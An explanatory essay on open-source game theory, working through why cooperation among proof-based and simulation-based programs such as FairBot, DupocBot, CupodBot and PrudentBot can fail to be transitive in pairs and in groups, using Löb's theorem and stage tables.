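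Mutual cooperation is still transitive under a tolerance if the programs form well-separated clusters. If any two programs in the same cluster differ by at most 0.5 and any two in different clusters differ by more, each program cooperates only with programs in its own cluster.

Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues developed a theory of such tests in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). They argue that full access to another player's code is rare in practice, while partial information is common. In their games, a program receives a single number, perhaps from a mediator, that measures how different the two programs are, and it never sees its opponent's code. It maps this number to an action or to a probability of each action. The simplest such program cooperates if the number is at most a threshold θ and defects otherwise.

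In the main example, two programs with thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ each observe a difference of |θ₁ − θ₂| plus noise. The noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each program. A program's threshold therefore affects both how much difference it tolerates and how different it is from other programs. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each program observes 1/4 plus noise. The program with threshold 1/2 cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. The other cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2. Both therefore cooperate with probability 1/8.

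If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate, and neither player gains by changing. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one program exploits the other. If one player lowers the threshold to 0.9, that player's program cooperates with probability 0.8 and its opponent with probability 0.9. The player gains 0.2 from defecting more often but loses 0.3 because the opponent also defects more often, and ends with 2.9 instead of 3.

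In this example, the two thresholds are equal in every equilibrium with any cooperation, but they can take many values. Two teams could each test their program against copies of itself, find a stable equilibrium, and still have chosen different thresholds.

Let A, B and C have thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with unequal tolerances and no noise. A and B differ by 0.2 and B and C by 0.3, which both programs in each pair tolerate. A and C differ by 0.5, which C tolerates but A does not, so A defects while C cooperates. With the payoffs used here for pair games, A earns 8, B earns 6 and C earns 3. When all programs have the same tolerance, two programs that differ by too much both defect, but with unequal tolerances the stricter program can exploit the more tolerant one.

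The measure of difference matters as much as the tolerance. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, with a suitable measure, a single number is enough to sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum payoff the other could force on them. The construction assigns a difference of 0 to the intended partner and 1 to every other program, so it works like an approved list with one entry and is just as strict towards unfamiliar programs.

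### Opposite burdens of proof

DupocBot, the bounded FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues, who introduced CupodBot, showed that DupocBot is never exploited. They also showed that CupodBot never exploits an opponent, because it defects only when it has a proof that the opponent defects.

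For large enough limits, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds like the friendlier program and many readers expected it to cooperate more easily. This again follows from Löb's theorem. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so the statement is provable, and both find the proof.

What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot? If we ignore the limits on proof length, the stage table gives a quick answer:

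| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot cooperates**: PA proves that CupodBot cooperates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PA proves that DupocBot defects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CupodBot cooperates** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so each falls back on its default. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and DupocBot exploits CupodBot.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for large proof limits but left it as an open problem. They explain that the two programs are mirror images with C and D exchanged, but that this doesn't quite prove they must make opposite moves, because C and D are not exchanged inside the proof checker. For example, if the proof language used a longer expression for one action than for the other, a proof about cooperation might fit within the limit when the matching proof about defection did not.

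Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 with a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Their argument has four steps.

1. The system is PA with one extra symbol for each action. Its only new axiom states that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
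2. Exchanging C and D throughout DupocBot's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot. If we make the exchange in both programs in a match, every proof search succeeds or fails as before, so both moves are reversed.
3. Suppose that DupocBot plays *a* and CupodBot plays *b*. After the exchange, CupodBot has taken DupocBot's place and must play the opposite of *a*. But it is still facing DupocBot, so it plays *b*, as before. Hence *b* is the opposite of *a*.
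4. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it is unexploitable. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The result holds for every proof limit, provided both programs have the same limit. It applies to this proof system, and a system that treats C and D unequally would need a separate argument. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof by machine.

CooperateBot completes the non-transitive triple. CupodBot cooperates with it at every limit, because the statement that CooperateBot defects is false and has no proof. DupocBot cooperates with it once the limit is long enough for the easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates. DupocBot then earns 3 + 5 = 8, CooperateBot earns 6, and CupodBot earns 3. The middle program can also be one that does not always cooperate, such as Duclaux and colleagues' TitForTatBot. It simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result,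 and it cooperates with both DupocBot and CupodBot.

An even stranger triple has CooperateBot in the middle and a copy of CupodBot on each side. Both copies cooperate with CooperateBot but defect against each other. Their texts are identical, so no measure of similarity would predict this defection.

### Limits on time and proof length

A program that must act by a deadline needs a default for when it hasn't reached an answer. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a simple example called BudgetBot. BudgetBot simulates its opponent's move against BudgetBot and copies the result, but it defects if the simulation takes more than one second.

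BudgetBot's partners can include both fast and slow programs. TitForTatBot is fast because it only runs BudgetBot against CooperateBot, which cooperates immediately. The ε-grounded FairBot can be slow. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it meets BudgetBot, each simulates the other simulating it, and the chain ends only when the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright.

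Suppose ε is 1 per cent and each round of simulation takes 20 milliseconds. BudgetBot then has time for 50 rounds, and the chain ends within 50 rounds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. In the other 60 per cent of encounters, BudgetBot runs out of time and defects. TitForTatBot cooperates reliably with both programs, but they do not cooperate reliably with each other. On a computer ten times as fast, BudgetBot would have time for 500 rounds and would cooperate more than 99 per cent of the time.

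A limit on proof length has similar effects, and the program's default action determines which mistake it makes. If the limit is too short to prove anything useful, DupocBot exploits even CooperateBot by defecting, while CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot and is exploited. Two DupocBots may also have different limits, one of them long enough to prove that CooperateBot cooperates but too short to prove that the other DupocBot does. The DupocBot with the shorter limit then defects against the other, which can't prove the false statement that its opponent cooperates and so defects too, although both still cooperate with CooperateBot.

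A modest increase in the limit may not be enough to prove that another program's search *fails*. Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because the proof would make it cooperate and so be a proof of something false. AntiBot therefore defects. If the consequences of every failed search of length k could be proved in at most k symbols, there would be a proof of that length that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it. So a proof that relies on a failed search may have to be longer than the limit of that search, and nobody knows in general by how much.

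Unequal limits can also create a link. The result for DupocBot and CupodBot assumed equal limits, but suppose DupocBot's is enormously larger. CupodBot still can't find a proof that DupocBot defects, because such a proof would also show that no contradiction has a proof within DupocBot's limit. By a theorem of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, showing that no proof up to length n reaches a contradiction takes at least some fixed power of n symbols, which is too long for CupodBot's limit. CupodBot therefore cooperates. DupocBot's limit is large enough for a proof that checks every string CupodBot examines and confirms that none of them proves DupocBot defects. DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and cooperates too.

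Even a search with no length limit can fall short if its axioms are too weak. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow partners called WaitFairBot. The version with parameter K has the formula

WaitFairBot(Z) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Z(WaitFairBot)),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. In a stage table, its row is 0 up to stage K, and it can become 1 only if the opponent's row is still 1 at stage K. FairBot's row doesn't last that long. With K = 1, WaitFairBot has a 0 at stage 0, so FairBot drops to 0 at stage 1, and both programs defect. CooperateBot's row never drops, so it cooperates with both and is the middle of another triple.

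A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2 is unaffected by WaitFairBot's zeros at stages 0 and 1, and the two cooperate. But no single choice of axioms is strong enough for every WaitFairBot. According to Barasz and colleagues, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

### Recognition in one direction only

The time limits in BudgetBot come from an attempt to avoid long chains of simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes sorting programs by a property called *niceness*. A nice program won't try to exploit an opponent it predicts will cooperate. A program could then cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others. Such a program would itself be nice, so the hope was that all such programs would recognise one another and cooperate.

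If this worked, niceness would be a kind in the sense described above, and the programs using it would form a single complete block. The post explains why it doesn't work.

A simple test for niceness is to run the opponent against CooperateBot, as TitForTatBot does. But the opponent can detect that it is playing CooperateBot, so it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

The post's more serious proposal, NiceProbeInspector, edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing any simulation of NiceProbeInspector's move against the opponent with the answer C. It then checks whether the edited program could still defect, and cooperates if the program could not. Neither program has to simulate the other, because the edit removes the code that would start a chain of simulations. The post presents the code as an illustration and doesn't claim that every part of the analysis would be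 practical.

When NiceProbeInspector meets BudgetBot, the edited copy of BudgetBot gets the answer C immediately instead of running its simulation. It therefore never reaches the one-second limit and always cooperates, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates too. In the real game, BudgetBot has to simulate NiceProbeInspector in full. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and earns 5, while NiceProbeInspector gets 0.

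NiceProbeInspector's test establishes what BudgetBot would do if it had determined that its opponent was going to cooperate, which can differ from what BudgetBot actually does. BudgetBot passed the test because it cooperates with partners it identifies as cooperative, but it didn't identify NiceProbeInspector as one. CooperateBot again completes the triple, since it is quick to simulate and always passes the niceness test.

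DupocBot avoids this kind of exploitation because it needs a proof of what the opponent does in the actual encounter. But it can still fail to recognize a cooperative opponent. Critch and colleagues say the opponent must cooperate *legibly*, in a way that DupocBot can verify within its limit. A program meant to cooperate may have code too tangled for DupocBot to verify. If that program is unexploitable, both sides defect.

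Two copies of NiceProbeInspector also defect against each other, because their code contains no simulation for the edit to replace and the analysis therefore reaches no conclusion. But each copy and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The edited FairBot always returns C, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates. In the real game, FairBot's simulation shows that NiceProbeInspector cooperates, so FairBot does too. Two copies of NiceProbeInspector and one ε-grounded FairBot therefore form a non-transitive triple.

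### Telling the causes apart

The moves on a missing link narrow down the cause, and changing one setting at a time will often identify it.

| Cause | Moves on the missing link | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Both defect if they have the same tolerance; otherwise the stricter program may exploit the other | The link appears when both tolerances exceed the measured difference |
| Opposite burdens of proof | One defects and the other cooperates, although neither has found a proof | The result stays the same when both proof limits rise together |
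| Time or proof limit | The program that ran out of time or proofs plays its default | The link appears with a higher limit or, for a time limit, a faster computer |
| Recognition in one direction | One program's test succeeds and it cooperates; the other reaches no conclusion and defects | The defector cooperates if we give it the other program's move directly |

More than one cause can apply at once. BudgetBot defects against both the ε-grounded FairBot and NiceProbeInspector because of its time limit, and a longer limit could restore cooperation in both pairs. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates BudgetBot with the time limit in place, so it usually defects when BudgetBot is likely to. But NiceProbeInspector removes the cause of the delay before it evaluates BudgetBot, so it always cooperates. Lengthening BudgetBot's limit would still leave NiceProbeInspector open to exploitation by other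 slow partners.

### Different methods that do cooperate

Programs don't need to use the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld's four compatible programs are FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues introduced, looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too.

The least obvious pairing is FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot, because one tries to prove what the other will do while the other tries to simulate the first. Let f be "FairBot cooperates" and e be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". The proof is short:

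1. PA ⊢ (□e → f), because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does.
2. PA ⊢ (f → e), because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. PA ⊢ (□e → e), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ e, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of e and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies its move. Simulation causes no difficulty here because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if FairBot does, much as if FairBot were playing its own copy.

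The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot cannot prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore uses a version of PrudentBot that only requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.99, and in the second case the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it only 5 per cent of the time. FairBot cooperates with both, so setting θ slightly too high makes cooperation among the three programs non-transitive when they would otherwise all cooperate.

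FairBots that use different formal systems can cooperate too, and Barasz and colleagues note that this holds even if the systems contradict each other. For example, two FairBots may search for proofs in systems that both include PA, but one system, PA+1, adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*.

The programs match, but this does not show that both are safe to use. The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent would also cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. That program actually defects, so it would exploit this FairBot.

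Oesterheld's results leave out limits on proof length, which can matter when one program's cooperation depends on another's proof search failing. Duclaux and colleagues studied a simulating program called EBot. Like PrudentBot, it refuses to cooperate with any program that cooperates with DefectBot. EBot cooperates with DupocBot because its simulations show DupocBot defecting against DefectBot and then cooperating with CooperateBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that EBot cooperates, which includes proving that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. It isn't known whether such a proof fits within DupocBot's limit. If it does, the two programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot exploits EBot, whose simulations had correctly shown that DupocBot can cooperate.

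## Working out what the whole group does

The pairwise matrix gives each program's move against one other program at a time. In the group game, a program's test has to cover all the others at once, so a group can fail to cooperate even if every pair cooperates.

For example, suppose programs use certificates to show one another that they will cooperate, and an encounter requires one certificate format that every program present can read. Program A reads formats 1 and 2, B reads 2 and 3, and C reads 1 and 3.

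| Who meets | Formats they can all read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | both cooperate |
| B and C | 3 | both cooperate |
| A and C | 1 | both cooperate |
| A, B and C | none | all defect |

This couldn't happen if the formats were successive versions of one standard and each program read an unbroken run of versions. The program whose run starts latest would share a version with the program whose run ends earliest, so the latest start would come no later than the earliest end. Every program would then read the version where the latest run starts. C reads formats 1 and 3 but not 2, so its formats aren't an unbroken run.

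Larger sets allow many more such surprises. Ten programs form 45 pairs and 968 groups of three or more, and in principle each of these larger groups needs its own calculation.

### Stable outcomes

One way to predict what a group does is to write down each program's condition for contributing and look for combinations of actions that fit all the conditions. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome *stable* if it satisfies each program's condition for the action that program takes. In the group game, an outcome is stable if the programs that contribute are exactly those whose condition for contributing is true.

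Their examples include votes in which some players say yes if a majority does and others say yes only if everybody does. For three players, let M₁ and M₂ contribute if and only if at least two of the three programs contribute, counting themselves. Let U contribute if and only if all three contribute. There are eight possible outcomes:

| M₁ | M₂ | U | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| contributes | contributes | contributes | yes |
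| contributes | contributes | keeps | yes |
| contributes | keeps | contributes | no: M₂ should contribute and U should not |
| keeps | contributes | contributes | no: M₁ should contribute and U should not |
| contributes | keeps | keeps | no: M₁ should keep |
| keeps | contributes | keeps | no: M₂ should keep |
| keeps | keeps | contributes | no: U should keep |
| keeps | keeps | keeps | yes |

Three outcomes are stable. Under the group payoffs from earlier, each program ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if none do. If only M₁ and M₂ contribute, they end with 4/3 each and U ends with 7/3. We can't tell from the conditions alone which outcome will happen.

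Replacing M₂ with a second copy of U removes the outcome with two contributors, because at least one of any two players would now require everybody to contribute. Only "all contribute" and "nobody contributes" remain. Van der Hoek and colleagues find the same two outcomes when all the players use the same condition, whether it requires a majority, everybody else, or at least one other player.

Other groups have no stable outcome. Suppose B contributes if and only if C does, while C contributes if and only if B does not. If B contributes, C must contribute too, but C contributes only if B keeps. If B keeps, C must keep too, but C contributes whenever B keeps.

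Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is *NP-complete*. A proposed outcome is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. If n programs have two actions each, there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so checking them all soon becomes impractical as n grows.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove this by turning logical formulas into groups of programs. For example, the formula "x or y, but not both" becomes three programs. Program x contributes if and only if program x contributes, a condition that either action satisfies. Program y works the same way. The third program, the checker, contributes if and only if the formula is false and the checker does not contribute.

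If the actions of x and y make the formula true, the checker keeps its unit and the outcome is stable. If they make it false, the checker has no consistent action, because keeping makes its condition true and contributing makes it false. So the stable outcomes match the formula's solutions one for one. This formula has two solutions, one where only x contributes and one where only y does. Counting stable outcomes is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of such formulas, which is #P-complete.

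### Proof-based programs in a group

Proof search gives every group exactly one outcome. This only requires extending the definition of a proof-based program from two players to n, which the forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* does.

As with pairs, a program's formula may mention the other players' actions only inside boxes. These can be their actions in the actual encounter or the actions they would take if a simpler program replaced that program. PrudentBot uses the second kind in the two-player case when it tests how its opponent would act against DefectBot. The definition could also cover replacing one of the *other* players with a simpler program, but the post leaves this out for brevity.

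In games with more than two actions, or with different actions for different players, a program needs information about which player it is, a formula for each of its actions, and a proof that exactly one of the formulas holds. The group game needs only one formula, for contributing.

The stage table works as before, with a row for each program in the group. If a formula refers to a replacement, we first fill in a separate table for the group with the replacement in it. The table still has only one solution, and the number of columns we need grows with the number of boxes rather than with the 2ⁿ possible outcomes.

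The matrix can also understate how much the group cooperates. Suppose that three programs each contribute if and only if PA proves that at least two others contribute. In a pair there is only one other program, so the condition "at least two others contribute" can't hold. The formula becomes □⊥, both rows are 1, 0, 0, 0, and both programs defect. In the group of three, every row starts at 1 and stays there, so all three contribute even though no two of them cooperate as a pair.

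### Which stable outcome proof search selects

Programs M₁, M₂ and U had three stable outcomes. To turn them into proof-based programs, we have to decide what each one tries to prove. One option is for a program to contribute only if PA proves that its condition holds, as FairBot does. The other is for it to contribute unless PA proves that its condition fails, as CupodBot does. Each program's condition refers to its own action as well as the others' actions. Barasz and colleagues prove that this is harmless as long as the references to its own action are also inside boxes.

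| What the programs look for | M₁ | M₂ | U | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three need a proof that their condition holds | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | everyone |
| All three contribute unless they prove that their condition fails | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | nobody |
| M₁ and M₂ need a proof that their condition holds; U contributes unless it proves that its condition fails | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | M₁ and M₂ |

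Each choice leads to a different stable outcome. All boxes are 1 at stage 0, so a program that needs a proof of its condition to contribute starts by contributing, and a program that keeps if it finds a proof that its condition fails starts by keeping. In all three rows, the starting actions happen to form a stable outcome, so every condition has the same value at stage 1 as at stage 0, and the rows never change.

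In the last row, U keeps its unit and ends with 7/3, while M₁ and M₂ end with 4/3. U's rule sounds more trusting than theirs, since it contributes unless it has evidence against doing so. But U proves that not everyone contributes, which is true because U itself keeps its unit.

Proof search also gives an answer when no stable outcome exists, as when B matches C and C does the opposite of B. If each acts on what PA can prove, B becomes FairBot and C becomes the contrary program, ¬□Z. FairBot then defects and the contrary program cooperates. Van der Hoek and colleagues would write FairBot's condition as "my partner cooperates", which is true here, but FairBot defects because its actual condition is that PA proves its partner cooperates, and PA can't prove this.

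### When everyone is certain to cooperate

The first row of the last table is an example of a general rule. Let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose that for each program a proof of E is enough to make it cooperate. The programs may have other reasons to cooperate as well, and their tests may differ. Löb's theorem then guarantees group-wide cooperation:

1. For each program i, PA ⊢ (□E → program i cooperates). This is the assumption about the tests.
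2. PA ⊢ (□E → E). If every program cooperates, E is true, so this combines the statements in line 1.
3. PA ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem.

Many tests meet the condition. If PA proves that everyone contributes, it also proves that at least one other program does, that a majority does and that all the others do. A program that requires any one of these proofs will therefore contribute. Program X also meets the condition, because whenever E has a proof, PA can verify that the proof exists. So a group containing FairBot, X and a program that requires only one other contributor will cooperate.

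We can do a quick check by looking at how each formula is built. If a formula uses only "and", "or" and boxes to combine statements that members of the group contribute in the actual encounter, a proof of E makes it true. If every program in the group has a formula like this, the group always cooperates. Formulas that contain "not", or that depend on what would happen with a replacement, need a stage table.

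Löb's theorem also guarantees that nobody contributes if a proof of this is enough to make every program keep its unit. Critch and colleagues use this to explain why institutions with CupodBot's policy could begin to defect once they understand each other. While they know little about each other, neither can prove that the other will defect, so both cooperate.

The programs don't have to use the same proof system. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a 2023 forum post by Andrew Critch, gives a theorem for three programs whose systems can be any three extensions of PA. Each program cooperates if its own system proves the sentence "if all three systems prove E, then E is true", where E is the statement that all three programs cooperate.

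The proof uses a lemma by James Payor instead of Löb's theorem. In these lines, □ means "provable in all three systems":

1. PA ⊢ E → (□E → E). If E is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. PA ⊢ □E → □(□E → E). A proof of E can be extended to a proof of anything that follows from E, including the sentence in brackets.
3. PA ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. This is how the programs work: if all three systems prove the sentence in brackets, all three programs cooperate.
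4. PA ⊢ □E → E. Chain lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □(□E → E). PA has just proved line 4, so all three systems prove it too, and PA can verify this.
6. PA ⊢ E. Combine lines 5 and 3.

Readers of the post worried that such a program might cooperate for a bad reason. If it could prove that E has no proof, then "if E is provable, E is true" would hold automatically and the program would cooperate. But a consistent system of this kind can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. When all three programs use PA, Löb's theorem gives the stronger result that PA proves □E → E only if it proves E. If this test is a program's only reason to cooperate, it cooperates only when everyone else does.

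The post also considers a more direct test, in which each program looks for a proof that the others cooperate. This also leads the whole group to cooperate, but the proof is longer because A has to reason about what B can prove about what C can prove. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the argument from Payor's lemma and about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The difference could matter for programs with limited proof searches, although the comments under the post only sketch a bounded version of the lemma and don't work out the proof lengths.

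Differences in code, programming language or proof system alone therefore don't stop a group from cooperating. Simulation also works well with differently written partners, but it is harder to extend to groups. With two opponents, the ε-grounded FairBot would have to simulate both with probability 1 − ε. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that each simulation would then start 2 − 2ε new ones on average.

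If ε is 1 per cent, each simulation starts 1.98 others on average, and after ten rounds there are on average more than 900. The process finishes with probability ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1 per cent. With a single opponent, each simulation starts fewer than one other on average, and the process finishes with probability 1.

### Agreeing on what to prove

Löb's theorem can support outcomes other than everyone contributing. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes programs that each carry out their part of an agreed plan if they can prove that the others will carry out theirs. By Löb's theorem, they all do. If one player departs from the plan, the others switch to their strategies from an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so the player who departed gains nothing.

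But the programs need to have the same plan, and the theorem doesn't determine which one. The post gives the example of three pirates dividing ten gold coins. Each pirate proposes a division, and if at least two proposals match, the pirates use that division. Otherwise, they lose the treasure. Suppose they plan to take 4, 3 and 3 coins. The second and third pirates would both do better by agreeing on 0, 5 and 5. But then the first pirate could offer the second a division of 4, 6 and 0. For any division, there are two pirates who would both gain by switching to another one.

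The group game is easier in this respect. If everyone contributes, any two programs have 4 units between them. If the third program still contributes, the two would have 11/3 if one kept its unit and 10/3 if both did, so they can't both gain by changing the plan together. Everyone contributing is therefore an obvious outcome for all the programs to aim at, and failures come from the tests they apply.

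### A group that fails although every pair cooperates

Consider three programs in the group game:

- **A** contributes if PA proves that all the others contribute and PA+1 proves that each of them would keep its unit if DefectBot took A's place.
- **B** contributes if PA proves that at least one other program contributes.
- **C** contributes if PA proves that all the others contribute.

When these programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, "at least one other" and "all the others" both mean the only opponent, so B and C are FairBots and A is PrudentBot. FairBots cooperate with each other and with PrudentBot, so every pair cooperates and the cooperation graph is complete.

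To find out what all three do together, we first need the results of A's DefectBot test, which puts DefectBot in A's place. C then needs a proof that both DefectBot and B contribute. DefectBot never contributes, so C's formula becomes □⊥. B needs a proof that DefectBot or C contributes, which now amounts to a proof that C contributes.

| With DefectBot in A's place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
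| C contributes: □⊥ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B contributes: PA proves that C contributes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C passes A's DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B passes A's DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C's only 1 is at stage 0, which the test ignores, so C passes. B also has a 1 at stage 1, because its row can't drop to 0 until one stage after C's, so B fails the test from stage 2 onwards.

We can now fill in the table for the actual encounter between A, B and C:

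| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that B and C contribute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C both pass A's DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A contributes** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B contributes**: PA proves that A or C contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C contributes**: PA proves that A and B contribute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

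The three programs drop out one after another:

1. At stage 2, A's row falls to 0 because B fails the DefectBot test. A's other requirement, a proof that B and C contribute, still holds at this stage.
2. At stage 3, C's row falls to 0. C requires all the others to contribute, and A did not do so at stage 2.
3. B is still at 1 at stage 3, because C was still contributing at stage 2 and B needs only one other contributor.
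4. At stage 4, B's row falls to 0 as well, since neither A nor C contributed at stage 3. The proof that A needed about B and C is now gone too.

The table no longer changes from stage 4 on. All three programs keep their units and end with 1 each, although they would have had 2 each if all had contributed.

B would have kept its unit if DefectBot had taken A's place, which is what A's test is meant to establish, but PA+1 can't prove it. B's decision depends on whether PA can prove that C contributes, and C's decision depends on whether PA can prove that DefectBot contributes. B's formula with DefectBot present is therefore equivalent to □□⊥, the same formula that program X has against DefectBot. The second box comes from C, since B's own code contains only one box and B behaves exactly like FairBot against a single opponent.

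Without A's DefectBot test, everyone would contribute. The remaining tests require proofs that others contribute, so a proof of E satisfies them all.

Testing each program with its own copies wouldn't reveal the problem either. Three copies of A all contribute, as do three copies of B and three copies of C. If DefectBot replaces one copy of A, each of the other two needs a proof that DefectBot contributes, so both have the row 1, 0, 0, 0 and pass the DefectBot test.

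As with pairs, these tables describe programs with unlimited proof searches. Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists, and a bounded version of A would have to handle failed proof searches by two partners. Duclaux and colleagues restrict their machine-checked framework to two players, so it doesn't cover this example.

### Changing how many contributors B and C require

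The outcome depends on how the requirements of B and C combine. If both need only one other contributor, C's condition becomes the same as B's. With DefectBot in A's place, each can then rely on the other:

| With DefectBot in A's place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B contributes: PA proves that C contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C contributes: PA proves that B contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
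| B and C both pass A's DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B and C really would contribute alongside DefectBot, so a stronger proof system would not help them pass. In the actual encounter, A keeps its unit and the other two contribute:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that B and C contribute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A contributes** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B contributes**: PA proves that A or C contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
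| **C contributes**: PA proves that A or B contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ends with 7/3 units, and B and C end with 4/3 each. A has a proof that B and C both contribute, and it exploits this by defecting. B and C can't be exploited in pairs, but they can in this group, because their condition requires only one other contributor, which lets the third program defect. They still end with more than the 1 unit each would have if nobody contributed, so their authors might reasonably accept this.

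Now suppose that B and C both require all the others to contribute. With DefectBot in A's place, neither can get the proof it needs, and both fall to 0 at stage 1:

| With DefectBot in A's place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B contributes: □⊥ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C contributes: □⊥ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C both pass A's DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PA+1 can prove both refusals, so A's test no longer stands in the way:

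| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B contributes**: PA proves that A and C contribute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C contributes**: PA proves that A and B contribute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three contribute and end with 2 units each. The results for the three combinations are:

| B requires | C requires | Who contributes | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with |
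|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one other | both others | nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one other | one other | B and C | 7/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| both others | both others | everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The matrix of pairs is identical in all three cases because B and C are FairBots in every pair, yet the group can have zero, two or three contributors. The number of contributors also doesn't consistently rise or fall as members become more tolerant. If we start with the group in which everyone contributes, making B more tolerant stops all the contributions, and making C more tolerant as well restores two of them.

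A's author can use the table to decide whether the DefectBot test is worthwhile. Without the test, A would end with 2 units in all three cases. With it, A gains 1/3 of a unit when both partners are tolerant, loses a whole unit when only one is, and ends with the same amount when both are strict. On average, A therefore benefits from the test only if it meets two tolerant partners more than three times as often as it meets a mixed pair.

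### The same failure in larger groups

With more programs, A may need an even stronger proof system to prove that the others would not contribute alongside DefectBot. For example, suppose a program D joins the original group. C still requires all the others to contribute, B now accepts one non-contributor among the others, and D accepts two. In pairs, B, C and D each still need their only opponent to cooperate, so all three are FairBots and every pair in the group cooperates.

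| With DefectBot in A's place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C contributes: PA proves that all three others do | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B contributes: PA proves that at least two others do | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D contributes: PA proves that at least one other does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C refuses because DefectBot does not contribute. Since neither DefectBot nor C contributes, B has only D left and refuses at the next stage. That leaves D with nobody, so D refuses too. Proving these refusals takes PA+1 for C, PA+2 for B and PA+3 for D. A's test in PA+1 fails here too, and again nobody contributes.

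Each new program that accepts one more non-contributor than the last adds another stage. In a group of n programs built this way, A needs PA+(n − 1) to prove that all the others would refuse. If A tested in PA+2, it would therefore cooperate with B and C in the original group of three, but adding D would make all four programs defect.

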